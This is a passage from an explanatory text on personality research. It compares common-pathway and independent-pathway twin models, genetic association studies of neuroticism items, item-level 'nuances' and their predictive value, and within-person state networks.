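Subtracting the second line from the first gives a² = 2 × [*r*(identical) − *r*(fraternal)]. The unshared environment is whatever makes identical twins differ, so e² = 1 − *r*(identical), and c² is the rest. Suppose talkativeness correlates .60 in identical twins and .40 in fraternal twins. Genes then account for 40 per cent of the variation, the shared environment for 20 per cent and the unshared environment for 40 per cent. If the correlations are instead .48 and .24, genes account for 48 per cent and the shared environment for none. Personality traits usually resemble the second case. Franić (2014) writes in *From Structural Equation Models to Next-Generation Sequencing* that the shared environment plays only a minor role in personality differences.

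These formulas depend on several assumptions. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect talkativeness, the extra similarity inflates the estimate of genetic influence. The simple model also assumes that genes matter equally in every environment. In one study that Franić describes, genes accounted for about 45 per cent of the differences in disinhibition, a trait related to sensation seeking, among twins without a religious upbringing, but less than 10 per cent among twins with one.

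The same reasoning works for two characteristics at once. Researchers correlate one twin's liking for parties with the other twin's talkativeness, separately for identical and fraternal twins. Twice the difference between these two correlations estimates the genetic covariance, the part of the ordinary correlation between liking parties and talkativeness that comes from genes. If the shared environment has no effect, the rest comes from the unshared environment.

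### Two routes from genes to items

In the common-pathway model, genes and environment reach the items only through the trait. Leaving out the shared environment, the model for item *i* is

answer*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × (aA + eE) + u*ᵢ*

The bracket is the trait, λ*ᵢ* is the item's loading and u*ᵢ* is the item's specific part, which can have its own genetic and environmental influences. For items *i* and *j*, the genetic covariance is λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ*a² and the environmental covariance is λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ*e². Dividing the first by the second cancels the loadings and leaves a²/e², so the ratio of genetic to environmental covariance must be the same for every pair of items.

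The independent-pathway model has no trait between the sources and the items:

answer*ᵢ* = a*ᵢ*A + e*ᵢ*E + u*ᵢ*

In the independent-pathway model, each item has its own genetic path a*ᵢ* and environmental path e*ᵢ*. The ratio for a pair of items is a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*/(e*ᵢ*e*ⱼ*), which can differ from pair to pair. If a*ᵢ*/e*ᵢ* is the same for every item, the model reduces to the common-pathway model. Because the common-pathway model is a special case, it can never fit better, so the test is whether it fits worse by more than chance would explain.

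Suppose the genetic paths are 0.7 for liking parties, 0.2 for talking and 0.6 for making friends, and the environmental paths are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4.

| Pair | Genetic covariance | Environmental covariance | Correlation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties and talking | .14 | .21 | .35 | 0.67 |
| Parties and friends | .42 | .12 | .54 | 3.5 |
| Talking and friends | .12 | .28 | .40 | 0.43 |

The ratios differ widely, so the common-pathway model fails. A questionnaire study without twin data could not show this, because it would give only the correlations in the fourth column, and a single factor with loadings of .69, .51 and .79 reproduces those three correlations almost exactly.

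Franić uses simulated data to show that ordinary factor analysis can mislead in such cases. One data set contained 12 items for 1,000 identical and 1,000 fraternal twin pairs. Genes grouped the items into two clusters, the unshared environment grouped them into two different clusters, and the shared environment affected all of them. Factor analysis of the ordinary correlations gave three factors that fit the data perfectly but matched neither grouping. Franić recovered the original structure by separating the correlations into genetic, shared-environment and unshared-environment parts and analysing each one.

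### Twin studies of personality

Franić applied the test to the NEO-FFI, a 60-item version of Costa and McCrae's questionnaire, in a study also published as an article, *The big five personality traits* (2014). The full sample was 7,900 Dutch adult twins, and the genetic models used the 2,805 complete pairs, 1,528 of them identical. The shared environment had no detectable effect on any item or trait score, so the models included only genes and the unshared environment. In the common-pathway model, the share of trait differences that genes accounted for ranged from 43 per cent for agreeableness to 58 per cent for openness.

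With one trait per item, the independent-pathway model has 120 paths, one genetic and one environmental for each item. The common-pathway model needs 65 parameters, made up of 60 loadings and one ratio of genetic to environmental influence for each of the five traits, so it imposes 55 constraints. If these constraints held, the chi-square difference between the models should be about 55, but it was 3,115 after a correction for the estimation method.

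A defender of the five traits could object that many items reflect more than one trait, so Franić repeated the comparison with 94 additional loadings that let items depend on several traits. The difference was now 4,034 for 149 constraints.

| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pathway, one trait per item | 40,477 | 14,195 | .036 |
| Independent pathway, one trait per item | 35,423 | 14,140 | .033 |
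| Common pathway, 94 extra loadings | 31,176 | 14,101 | .029 |
| Independent pathway, 94 extra loadings | 25,831 | 13,952 | .025 |

The failure looks much smaller in the last column, where all four models fit closely by the usual standard. Franić replies that the comparison between models matters more than how well each one fits, because it isolates the constraint that a mediating trait implies. That is right if the claim being tested is that genes and environment act only through five traits. The data clearly reject that claim, but they don't show that it is far from the truth.

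Another result from the same study supports the view that genes act through the traits. Franić split the correlations among the 60 items into a genetic and an environmental part and factor-analysed each. Both parts gave five factors that closely resembled the Big Five. The independent-pathway model does not require this resemblance. Franić suggests that a few items may have caused the failed test, that a technical assumption such as linearity may be wrong, or that the resemblance may be a coincidence. Coincidence seems the least likely explanation, since the two analyses sorted 60 items into much the same five groups. A later comparison of the two models for the Big Five also favoured independent pathways, but there the environmental part gave only four factors because two of the five had merged.

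Genetic and environmental influences don't always have the same factor structure. Franić also analysed mothers' ratings of 11,565 Dutch twins, aged about ten, on 31 items covering anxiety, depression, withdrawal and physical complaints. The independent-pathway model again fitted better, by 1,066 for 25 constraints in the version with three factors. The best model had two genetic factors, one factor for the shared environment and four for the unshared environment, although several others fitted almost as well. Ordinary factor analysis had not shown clearly whether there were three or four factors, which may be because it mixes these sources together.

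A joint test of the five traits doesn't show which ones fail it. Johnson and Krueger (2004), in *Genetic and environmental structure of adjectives*, modelled each of the Big Five separately, using trait adjectives and data from a nationwide US twin study. Other researchers have compared facets. In data on 490 identical and 317 fraternal twins from the National Merit Twin Study, models that required shared influences to pass through the trait fitted worse for three of the five traits.

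Lewis and Bates (2014), in *How genes influence personality*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the six HEXACO traits. For each trait, one common genetic factor was enough to explain the genetic covariance among its facets, although each facet also had genetic influences of its own. This supports a coherent genetic basis for each trait, but the common pathway model also requires environmental influences to follow the same pattern. The example with parties, talking and friends has a single genetic factor too, yet it doesn't fit the common pathway model.

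The difference between facet scores and single items may also explain part of the disagreement. A facet score averages several items, so the peculiarities of each item partly cancel out. Genes could act through something close to a trait at the level of facets, while the exact wording of 60 items still produces many small violations of that pattern.

Passing moods could add to these violations. Someone who fills in a questionnaire on a bad day may exaggerate how helpless and tense they are, but give their usual answer about worrying. The mood counts as unshared environment and affects several items at once without changing the person's lasting neuroticism. The ratios would then differ between pairs even if neuroticism were a real common cause. Measuring the same twins on several occasions would help separate passing moods from lasting neuroticism.

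### Measured genes

Twin models estimate the total effect of genes without identifying any of them. A genome-wide association study tests millions of places in the genome where people commonly differ. A person carries zero, one or two copies of a variant at each place, and researchers check whether people with more copies score higher on a trait. If a variant acts only through neuroticism, its effect on each item must equal its effect on neuroticism multiplied by the item's loading.

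Cramer and colleagues made an early test of this kind in their 2012 article on personality networks, examining seven genetic variants in 1,625 people. None affected latent neuroticism, but three affected single items, as one would expect if genes act on the components of a network.

The sample was far too small to support this conclusion. Later studies found that most variants related to neuroticism each explain well under 0.05 per cent of its variation. A study of 1,625 people has only about a 9 per cent chance of detecting a variant that explains 0.02 per cent, so finding no effect on the trait is weak evidence that there is none. The effects on single items could also be due to chance. Even on a 12-item scale, testing seven variants against each item takes 84 tests, and about four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold if no variant had any effect.

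Mats Nagel and colleagues did a much stronger study in 2018, using several hundred thousand participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They ran a separate genome-wide analysis for each of 12 yes/no neuroticism items. They then calculated genetic correlations, which measure how closely the genetic influences on two items correlate, with 1 being a perfect correlation. These ranged from .38 to .91, with an average of .63. The researchers found 255 regions of the genome related to at least one item, 138 of them to only one.

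These figures are weaker evidence against a common cause than they seem. The common-pathway model allows each item its own genetic influences, so it doesn't require genetic correlations of 1. If every item had a genetic loading of .80 on one factor, all the genetic correlations would be .64. A region may also count as specific to one item only because it narrowly passed the significance threshold for that item and narrowly missed it for others.

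The way the items group together is a bigger problem for a single factor. Nagel and colleagues found two clusters of genetically similar items. They called one depressed affect, which included loneliness, mood swings and feeling miserable, and the other worry, which included being tense, nervous and a worrier. One genetic factor can't explain why items correlate more strongly within these clusters than between them, but two related factors could.

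Genomic structural equation modelling (Genomic SEM), which Andrew Grotzinger and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests single variants more directly. The method builds a latent factor from the genetic correlations among items or disorders. It then compares two models for each variant, one in which the variant affects the items or disorders only through the factor and one in which it affects each of them directly. The heterogeneity statistic, Q, measures how much worse the first model fits.

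Suppose three neuroticism items have loadings of .80, .70 and .50, and one copy of a variant raises the answers by 0.024, 0.003 and 0.004 standard deviations. The effect on the factor that comes closest to all three is about 0.017, which predicts effects of 0.014, 0.012 and 0.008. In a sample of half a million people, each observed effect might have a standard error of 0.002. If the errors are unrelated, Q is the sum of the squared misses, each divided by the squared standard error:

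Q = Σ*ᵢ* (observed*ᵢ* − predicted*ᵢ*)² / 0.002² ≈ 52

If the variant acted only through the factor, Q would be about 2 on average. A value of 52 is strong evidence that this variant mainly affects the first item. Grotzinger and colleagues applied the method to neuroticism items and found some variants that fitted the common factor and others that did not.

However, the factor in Genomic SEM summarises only genetic correlations. A variant that passes the test affects these items in the same way as other genes do, but the test doesn't show that experiences act through the same factor. That requires evidence from a twin study.

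The largest recent genetic studies again examined whole traits. In 2024, Priya Gupta and colleagues combined data from US military veterans with earlier results, for a total of about 237,000 to 683,000 people per trait. They found 208 regions of the genome linked to neuroticism, 14 to extraversion, seven to openness, three to agreeableness and two to conscientiousness. The number for neuroticism is high partly because its sample was larger. In 2025, Ted Schwaba and colleagues combined data from 46 groups of participants, with 611,000 to 1.14 million people per trait. They reported 1,257 variants linked to the traits, and common variants together explained about 5 to 9 per cent of the differences between people in each trait score.

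Neither number of variants shows that genes act on the traits themselves. If a variant raises one of 12 equally weighted items by 0.024 standard deviations and doesn't affect the others, it raises their average by 0.002 on the same scale. With enough people, researchers will detect this effect and may call the variant a gene for neuroticism. Franić argues that this description is justified only if the variant affects all the items that depend on neuroticism.

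Schwaba and colleagues also found very similar genetic effects across questionnaires, and across self-ratings and ratings by people close to the participants. The results therefore don't depend on the wording of one questionnaire. But most extraversion questionnaires ask about company, talking and cheerfulness in some form, so a gene that affects talking alone could produce similar results on all of them.

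### What a failed common pathway shows

If the common pathway model fails, genes and environment can't be making characteristics go together through a single trait alone. There could still be several common causes. In the example with parties, talking and friends, A and E are two common causes with different patterns. Two narrower traits, one more heritable than the other, could also produce different ratios for different pairs.

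A network can also fail the test, because direct causation between characteristics creates genetic covariance. Mottus and Allerhand give the example of genetic variants that make people more likely to smoke. Because smoking causes lung cancer, these variants are related to lung cancer too, although they affect it only through smoking. Similarly, a gene that directly affects only how much people like parties will be related to how much they talk if parties make people talk more.

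In a network, where one trait influences another, the ratio of genetic to environmental covariance between the two depends on how heritable the influencing trait is. Suppose the variation in liking for parties is 60 per cent genetic and 40 per cent environmental, and raising it by one standard deviation raises talking by half a standard deviation. The genetic covariance between the two is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the environmental covariance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, a ratio of 1.5. If the variation in cheerfulness is only 20 per cent genetic, and cheerfulness has an equally strong effect on making friends, the ratio for that pair is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25.

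Conversely, a network can pass the test. In the mutualism example from earlier, four characteristics help one another to grow, and every pair correlates .67. If genes account for 40 per cent of the variation in each characteristic's own limit, every correlation consists of a genetic part of .27 and an environmental part of .40. Because the ratio is the same for every pair, the common-pathway model fits perfectly, although the simulation contains no trait. Such a network would also explain why Franić found the same five factors in both parts of the data, since genetic and environmental differences would spread along the same links.

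The test is therefore good at checking whether everything passes through one trait, but poor at choosing between traits and networks. Franić similarly notes that rejecting the common pathway in the childhood data did not establish the independent-pathway model. A mutualism model or a network might fit better than either.

### Which characteristic affects which

Direction-of-causation models use twin data to test whether one characteristic affects another, and in which direction. Suppose liking parties and talkativeness correlate .50, and identical twins correlate .60 on liking parties and .40 on talkativeness. If liking parties affects talkativeness, one twin's liking for parties is related to the other twin's talkativeness only because the twins are similar in how much they like parties, so the correlation between the two should be .50 × .60 = .30. If talkativeness affects liking parties,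 it should be .50 × .40 = .20. For fraternal twins who correlate half as strongly on each trait, the predictions are .15 and .10.

The method works best when the two characteristics differ clearly in how much they depend on genes and on each kind of environment. If identical twins correlated .50 on both characteristics, both causal directions would predict the same value, .25. Personality characteristics differ little in these respects, because most are moderately heritable and few show any effect of the shared environment. Measurement error is also a problem, because careless answers lower the correlation between twins and can make the characteristic with the better questionnaire look like the cause.

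The simple version also assumes that no hidden common cause affects both characteristics and that influence runs in only one direction. Network researchers expect two-way influence, and allowing it makes the model almost impossible to refute. When only genes and the unshared environment matter, two effects of suitable strength, one in each direction, can produce almost any combination of genetic and environmental covariance between two characteristics. The same is true of larger networks in which every characteristic may affect every other. Twin data can therefore count against a network only if its proponents say in advance which links are missing.

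Measured genetic variants provide a more promising test because they can serve as natural interventions. Mendelian randomisation relies on parents passing on their variants more or less at random, so people with and without a given variant should be similar in most other ways. In the symmetric network from the previous section, raising liking for parties by 1.00 raises talking by 0.56. A variant that acts first on liking for parties should therefore have about 0.56 times as large an effect on talking as on liking for parties. In the matching common-cause model, a variant that acts through extraversion should have an effect on talking that is 0.70/0.80, or about 0.88, times its effect on liking for parties. A variant that acts only on the part of liking for parties that extraversion doesn't explain should not affect talking.

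To use this test, researchers have to know that a genetic variant affects talking only through liking for parties. Many genes affect several things at once, so they are fat-handed in the same way as a training course. Gupta and colleagues used Mendelian randomisation to study neuroticism, depression and anxiety. Their results suggested that neuroticism raises the risk of both disorders and that both disorders raise neuroticism, which is the kind of feedback a network would produce. But neuroticism questionnaires ask about sadness and worry, which are also symptoms of these disorders, so part of the apparent influence may come from measuring the same characteristics twice.

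## What single items predict beyond broad traits

In the one-factor model, liking parties is related to the rest of a person's life only through extraversion. But single items are often partly heritable even after removing what they share with the broad traits. Psychologists have therefore tested whether what is specific to an item is a lasting feature of a person, and whether it helps predict anything.

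### Nuances

In 2015, McCrae proposed a level of personality below traits and facets, made up of narrow, stable characteristics he called nuances. Researchers usually measure a nuance with one item or a few near-identical ones. For example, bitterness and touchiness may be two nuances of angry hostility, a facet of neuroticism. Different items can measure the same nuance. In the trust facet discussed in *The finer details* (Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues, 2022), "Is suspicious of others' intentions" and "Assumes the best about people" probably measure one nuance from opposite ends, while "Has a forgiving nature" measures another.

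A scale's internal consistency depends on how strongly its items correlate with one another, while its retest reliability depends on how similarly people answer the whole scale a second time. Retest reliability turned out to be the better guide to which facets are stable, heritable and visible to other people. McCrae's explanation was that people respond consistently to what is peculiar to each item, as well as to what the items share. These item-specific responses count as real differences between people in retest reliability, but as error in internal consistency.

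To isolate the peculiar part, researchers predict each item from the broader scores and keep what is left. For the 240 items of the NEO-PI-R, this remainder is

remainder*ᵢ* = answer*ᵢ* − (b₀ + b₁ × facet₁ + b₂ × facet₂ + … + b₃₀ × facet₃₀)

The bracketed term is the best prediction of the answer from all 30 facet scores. Researchers first remove the item from its own facet score, because otherwise the answer would help predict itself. The five trait scores are sums of facet scores, so predicting from the facets adjusts for the traits too. If the remainder, the answer minus this prediction, were only carelessness and chance, it would not reappear years later, friends would not notice it, and identical twins would be no more alike in it than fraternal twins.

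*Personality traits below facets* (Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues, 2017) ran all three tests on German twins. It compared the self-ratings of 1,492 people with ratings by people who knew them, retested 400 people after about five years, and estimated heritability from 690 twin pairs. *Personality characteristics below facets* (Mõttus, Sinick and colleagues, 2019) repeated the tests with 6,287 people from six other countries and pooled the two sets of results. The table gives the median across the 240 items.

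| Test | Whole item, 2017 | Remainder, 2017 | Whole item, pooled | Remainder, pooled | Pooled remainder, corrected for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | .28 | .12 | .28 | .12 | .24 |
| Stability (5 years in 2017, about 12 pooled) | .53 | .34 | .41 | .24 | .48 |
| Heritability | .26 | .14 | .28 | .14 | .28 |

The last column corrects for random error in single answers. The correction doubles each figure because, in a different questionnaire, remainders correlated only about .50 when people answered again 8 to 14 days later.

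These remainders are small but real. In the pooled data, 72 per cent of the items passed all three tests, even after a correction for the number of tests. In the 2017 data, 116 of the 240 remainders were significantly heritable. When the researchers shuffled the remainders among the twins, only three were significantly heritable. The results are notable because the questionnaire's designers had chosen items for what they share with other items.

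Many of the strongest remainders came from particular tastes, such as trying new foods, riding roller coasters and watching distressing films. Two people with the same score for excitement seeking may differ in whether they prefer loud music or roller coasters, and genes seem to explain part of that difference. Mottus and colleagues suggest that genes may push people in quite general directions and that people then settle into the activities that suit them, which wouldn't require a separate gene for each taste.

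The evidence for heritability is weaker than the evidence for stability. When other people rated the German twins, the median heritability of the remainders was only .04. Identical twins may share habits of answering as well as tastes, which would make their self-ratings more alike. One such habit, agreeing with statements regardless of their content, was 39 per cent heritable. Removing its effect lowered the median for self-ratings only from .14 to .13, but other shared habits may remain. Mõttus and colleagues also compared each twin's self-ratings with other people's ratings of the co-twin, which avoids this problem, and found a median of .52. However, at least a quarter of the item estimates were zero and at least a quarter were one, so this median is very uncertain.

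Each remainder also contains a little of the broader trait, because the other items in a facet measure that trait imperfectly. If a facet has eight items, all with loadings of .60, it accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in a remainder, which is far too little to produce a stability of .24.

### Comparing predictions fairly

A prediction from 60 items always fits the people used to build it at least as well as one from five trait scores, because the trait scores are sums of the items. Part of that advantage is due to chance, because among 300 people, 60 predictors unrelated to an outcome will explain about 20 per cent of its variation, while five will explain about 2 per cent.

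Researchers deal with this in two steps. First, they use penalised regression, which discourages large weights. One version, the elastic net, looks for the weights b*ᵢ* that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ(outcome − prediction)² + k × Σ*ᵢ*[m|b*ᵢ*| + (1 − m)b*ᵢ*²]

The first part is the misfit summed over people, and the second is the penalty summed over predictors. The number k sets the size of the penalty, and m, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its two components. The |b*ᵢ*| component removes weak predictors, and the b*ᵢ*² component spreads the weight over correlated predictors.

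In the second step, researchers apply the same weights to people whose data were not used to choose them. The squared correlation between predicted and actual outcomes in this test sample is the share of variation explained. Weights that reflect only chance make predictions worse in new people, so adding predictors no longer automatically increases that share.

In 2018, Anne Seeboth and René Mõttus compared traits and items in this way, using 50 items and 40 outcomes from a long-running British study of more than 8,000 people. The outcomes included income, internet use and racial attitudes, and most were recorded five years after the questionnaire. Stewart and colleagues report that the outcomes' associations with the items were on average about 30 per cent stronger than with the five traits, and that the items predicted 37 of the 40 outcomes better. Seeboth and Mõttus also simulated outcomes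 that depended only on the traits, and found that the trait scores predicted these better than the items did. The items' advantage in the real data was therefore not a result of having more predictors.

Stewart and colleagues repeated the comparison with 6,126 American adults, a 60-item questionnaire and 53 outcomes. About half of the participants answered questions on each outcome. The researchers chose the weights using two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the remaining third, repeating this for 100 random splits.

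| Predictors | Variation explained, average | Variation explained, median | Overlap between predictions, first survey | Overlap between predictions, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 traits | 16.6% | 13.4% | .45 | .34 |
| 15 facets | 18.0% | 14.8% | .40 | .28 |
| 60 items | 20.9% | 20.1% | .31 | .24 |

Items gave the best predictions for 51 outcomes, and facets did for the other two. The last two columns show how well a prediction made for one outcome also predicts other outcomes, compared with the predictions made for those outcomes. Trait scores tend to predict that the same people will do well at everything, whereas items distinguish better between outcomes.

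Facets don't always predict better than broad traits. The editorial *50 Facets of a Trait* cites 2013 work by Salgado, Moscoso and Berges that contradicts the usual finding.

Single items do not always seem to improve prediction. In the German data, no single item's remainder was significantly related to life satisfaction. But with about 840 people and the strict threshold the researchers used, only correlations stronger than about .13 would count as significant. Testing items one by one can therefore miss what they predict together. Sixty unrelated items that each correlated .05 with life satisfaction would all fall below that threshold, although together they would explain 15 per cent of its variation.

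### A result that proves less than it seems

Stewart and colleagues also made predictions from the remainders alone, which explained 20.0 per cent of the variation on average, almost as much as the whole items did. They conclude that the information relevant to an outcome often lies in what is unique to each item.

The remainders may still contain some information about the traits. The remainders explained 20.0 per cent and the traits explained 16.6 per cent, so if the two did not overlap, together they should explain more than 36 per cent. The whole items, which contain both, explained only 20.9 per cent.

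The likely reason is that the researchers took each item out of its own facet score before calculating its remainder. Suppose a trait has four items that all correlate .50 with one another. The best prediction of any item is then a quarter of the sum of the other three, so the first remainder is

remainder₁ = item₁ − 0.25 × (item₂ + item₃ + item₄)

The four remainders add up to exactly a quarter of the sum of the items, because each item appears once in full and three times with a weight of −0.25. Each remainder contains only a little of the trait, but a regression that receives all of them can rebuild the trait score. With 60 items and 15 facets the algebra is longer, but the regression can generally undo the adjustment in the same way. The results for facets adjusted for traits also show this, as the facets explained 18.0 per cent both before and after the adjustment.

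Comparing whole items with traits avoids this problem. On average, the items contained about four percentage points of useful information missing from the five trait scores.

### Overlap and answering habits

Some of that extra information may be trivial. Forgiveness was among the best-predicted outcomes in the American study, with more than 45 per cent of its variation explained, but the questionnaire includes the item "Has a forgiving nature". In the German study, the remainder of an item about attending sports events correlated .48 with self-rated interest in sport. Mõttus and colleagues acknowledge that some of these associations are nearly tautologous. But this overlap can't explain all of the items' advantage, because most outcomes in the British study didn't resemble any item.

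In the American study, participants also reported both their personality and the outcomes. People who tend to describe themselves favourably will do so on both questionnaires. When Stewart and colleagues adjusted the items for this tendency, the average correlation between a trait and an outcome fell from .20 to .11. The five traits together still predicted the outcomes as well as before, but a regression can largely undo this adjustment too.

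The habit of agreeing with everything distorts single items more than trait or facet scores, where it mostly cancels out because half of the items in each of this questionnaire's scales are worded in the opposite direction. A regression with 60 items can therefore use the habit to predict any outcome measured by agreement with statements.

One outcome, identity foreclosure, means committing to an identity without exploring alternatives. People who scored high on it tended to describe themselves as full of energy but rarely excited or eager, and as inventive but having difficulty imagining things. Stewart and colleagues interpreted these answers as a nuanced description of someone "shrewd yet unimaginative", but some of these people may simply have agreed with most of the statements.

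### Body mass index

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. It avoids some of these problems because medical staff can measure it, as they did in an Estonian sample that the German study used for comparison. People high in neuroticism tend to have a somewhat higher BMI. In a 2009 study by Antonio Terracciano and colleagues, this association came from one facet, impulsiveness, and within that facet from two items about eating, so it may not mean that negative emotions lead to weight gain.

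A few items can easily give a whole scale an apparent effect. Suppose that impulsiveness has eight items, each pair correlates .25, and only the two eating items are related to BMI, at .20 each. The correlation between the total score and BMI is then

(2 × .20) / √(8 + 56 × .25) = .40 / 4.69 ≈ .09

The number under the square root is the variance of the total score. A researcher who looked only at the total score would report that impulsive people are heavier, although six of the eight items are unrelated to weight. So a programme that taught people to control their temper or spending would be unlikely to help them lose weight.

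In the pooled data from 2019, "overeats favourite foods" had the strongest correlation with BMI of all 240 remainders, at .16. The German study had also linked higher BMI to giving up on self-improvement and to making detailed plans before a trip, but in the replication samples these less obvious correlations were at most .03 in size and not significant.

Mottus and colleagues then tested whether the remainders predict BMI in a new country. They weighted each remainder by its correlation with BMI in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, and added up the results for each person in a Danish sample. In a regression that also included age, gender and all 30 facet scores, a person one standard deviation higher on this total had a BMI 0.15 standard deviations higher on average. Because the regression included the facet scores, the total wasn't predicting BMI just by duplicating the information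 in them. The figure was still 0.11 when the researchers left out every impulsiveness item, so most of the extra predictive power didn't depend on the items about eating.

These findings don't show that overeating explains the difference in weight, because being heavier may make people more likely to judge that they eat too much. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Arumäe and colleagues on such reverse causation.

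### Must a cause show in every item?

Results like these led Mõttus to propose a test in 2016. If a trait causes an outcome, all of the trait's items should predict that outcome in proportion to their loadings. By this test, if only the eating items predict BMI, impulsiveness as a whole is not the cause. Several psychologists published replies in the same journal issue.

Asendorpf (2016) argues in *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion* that broad traits are useful for describing people and predicting what will happen to them, but don't explain it. He cites a 1959 study in which the best predictor of relapse among psychiatric patients was the thickness of a patient's file. A thick file reflects many long-lasting problems, so it predicts well, but it doesn't show what the problems are or how to treat them. Asendorpf thinks conscientiousness predicts a long life in the same way, by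 adding up many separate causes. He concludes that broad traits can be dismissed completely within a network theory.

A total can have effects of its own, as an exam mark does, so the thick file is a good warning but doesn't establish such a general conclusion. Van Bork and colleagues also give the example of a train, where the time it takes to find a seat depends on the number of passengers, and knowing how many are women doesn't help predict it. But the number of high heels on the train does depend on the number of women. They suggest testing which case applies to BMI with a model in which impulsiveness affects BMI and the two eating items may also affect it directly. If the items have no direct effects, the total is enough.

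Baumert, Schmitt and Blum object to Mõttus's test itself. In their invented example, extraversion makes people both more sociable and more dominant. Sociability helps them find a partner, while dominance puts relationships at risk. Suppose extraversion affects sociability by .70 and dominance by .60, and these in turn affect the chance of being married by .30 and −.35. The two routes then cancel out:

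.70 × .30 − .60 × .35 = .21 − .21 = 0

In this example, sociability correlates .15 with being married, dominance correlates −.22, and extraversion has zero correlation. Extraversion is therefore not a cause of marriage by Mõttus's test, even though it affects marriage through both sociability and dominance.

Baumert and colleagues are right that uneven correlations can't settle whether a trait is a cause. They suggest splitting sociability and dominance into a part that comes from extraversion and a part that doesn't, then seeing which part is related to marriage. That would also fail here, because the part that comes from extraversion is extraversion on a different scale, and it doesn't correlate with marriage. A researcher would have to hold dominance constant to see the positive route through sociability. The example also supports half of Mõttus's argument, since sociability and dominance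 are not interchangeable signs of extraversion, and anyone who wanted to help people marry would have to treat them separately.

Clark, Durbin and Hicks note that correlations may also be uneven because some items are measured with more error than others. Random error lowers an item's loading and its correlation with the outcome by the same proportion, so researchers can allow for it by taking the loadings into account. Chance differences between items are harder to deal with. In a sample of 1,000 people, items that all have a true correlation of .10 with an outcome will mostly show correlations between .04 and .16. The replications matter because differences between items in a single study can easily be due to chance.

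### Narrower common causes

The findings on nuances refute the strict one-factor model, in which items differ only in their loadings and in random error. They don't refute common causes in general, because a defender of the common-cause view can add narrower ones:

answer*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × F + μ*ᵢ* × N + v*ᵢ*

Here F is the broad trait, N is a nuance, μ*ᵢ* is the item's loading on the nuance and v*ᵢ* is what remains. Mõttus and colleagues suggest that an item about roller coasters may measure a liking for speed, which would also show in answers about downhill skiing, drag racing and motorcycles. That liking would be a common cause of several answers, as extraversion is supposed to be, but with a much narrower range. McCrae co-wrote the paper, which treats nuances as traits in the sense of five-factor theory.

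Network theorists can explain the same findings, since they expect each component of personality to have its own causes and effects. But the prediction studies relate items to outcomes such as income and weight, so they don't show whether the components affect each other. Liking speed could be stable, partly genetic and useful for predicting accidents without making anyone more talkative or more fond of parties.

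Mottus and Allerhand note that a hierarchy extending down to single items requires separate influences at every level, which makes the common-cause view less simple. According to Stewart and colleagues, a useful list of nuances might contain 100 to 200. A theory with that many common causes can fit the evidence, but it no longer explains hundreds of tendencies with a handful of variables.

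## Whether one state leads to another within a person

To find out whether liking parties makes people more talkative, researchers can follow the same people for days or weeks and check which change comes first. Cramer and colleagues expected such data to provide the first test of their network theory.

A state is how someone has felt, thought or behaved over a short period, such as the last few hours. Researchers usually measure states by experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to report them. States vary around a person's usual level, so a quiet person can still be outgoing for an afternoon.

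### Predicting one report from the last

The standard model, vector autoregression, predicts each state from all the states in the previous report. For a woman who reports how outgoing and how happy she has been, it might be

outgoing*ₜ* = 0.3 × outgoing*ₜ*₋₁ + 0.1 × happy*ₜ*₋₁ + e*ₜ*

happy*ₜ* = 0.2 × outgoing*ₜ*₋₁ + 0.4 × happy*ₜ*₋₁ + d*ₜ*

Here *t* is the current report and *t* − 1 the one before. All scores are distances from her own average, and e and d are the parts of the current scores that the previous report doesn't predict. Suppose a lively lunch makes her 10 points more outgoing than usual but no happier. The model predicts that she will be 3 points more outgoing and 2 points happier than usual at the next report, and 1.1 and 1.4 points at the one after that. The effect then fades.

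Researchers draw these numbers as a lagged network, with an arrow of 0.2 from outgoing to happy, an arrow of 0.1 back, and a loop from each state to itself. The leftover parts, e and d, may also correlate within the same report, and researchers draw these correlations as a second, same-moment network with undirected lines. A cause must come before its effect, and an arrow in the lagged network meets that one condition for causation, but something other than causation may still explain it.

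Cramer and colleagues illustrated the approach with networks of anxiety, low mood, irritability and the pleasantness of events for four people. They showed what a test might look like but did not carry one out. Four people can't show how common a pattern is, and four separately estimated networks would differ somewhat by chance even if the people were alike. A single bad mood could also raise anxiety, low mood and irritability together, and could make the same events seem less pleasant.

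### States that rise and fall together

Mõttus and Allerhand expect that if an underlying trait fluctuates, all its characteristics will fluctuate with it. Mõttus, Epskamp and Francis (2016) examined this in *Within- and between individual variability of personality characteristics and physical exercise*, using two groups of mostly students. In the first, 26 people answered prompts three times a day, typically for about three weeks. In the second, 62 people answered five times a day for about ten days. Across 3,516 reports, they rated things such as how worried, organised or outgoing they had been since the last report. Only about a third of the variation in a typical rating came from lasting differences between people, and the rest was change within people, mixed with measurement error.

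To study the changes alone, the researchers set each person's average rating to zero. Factor analysis gave three factors in both groups, which resembled neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness. The factors overlapped considerably, with extraversion and conscientiousness correlating .57 in one group and .51 in the other. *Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* reports that all five factors fit well both within and between people, in three samples totalling 1,041 people. The five-factor structure therefore has more support within people than McCrae and Costa conceded, at least when researchers pool everyone's reports.

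But pooling can hide differences between people. Mõttus and colleagues looked separately at the seven people in the first group who had given more than 60 reports each. A three-factor model fitted their pooled reports tolerably, with an RMSEA of .060. When the model was fitted to each person separately, the fit worsened to an RMSEA of .116, even though the loadings could differ from person to person. Each person had given only about 80 reports, so the poor fit could have been due to chance. To check, the researchers shuffled the reports among the seven people 100 times, and the fit never worsened by a comparable amount. The same three factors did not describe all seven people, as one would expect from Molenaar's simulations.

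### One fluctuating cause

States can also predict one another over time without any direct influence. In a dynamic factor model, a single unobserved cause fluctuates and moves all the states:

F*ₜ* = φ × F*ₜ*₋₁ + s*ₜ*

answer*ᵢₜ* = λ*ᵢ* × F*ₜ* + u*ᵢₜ*

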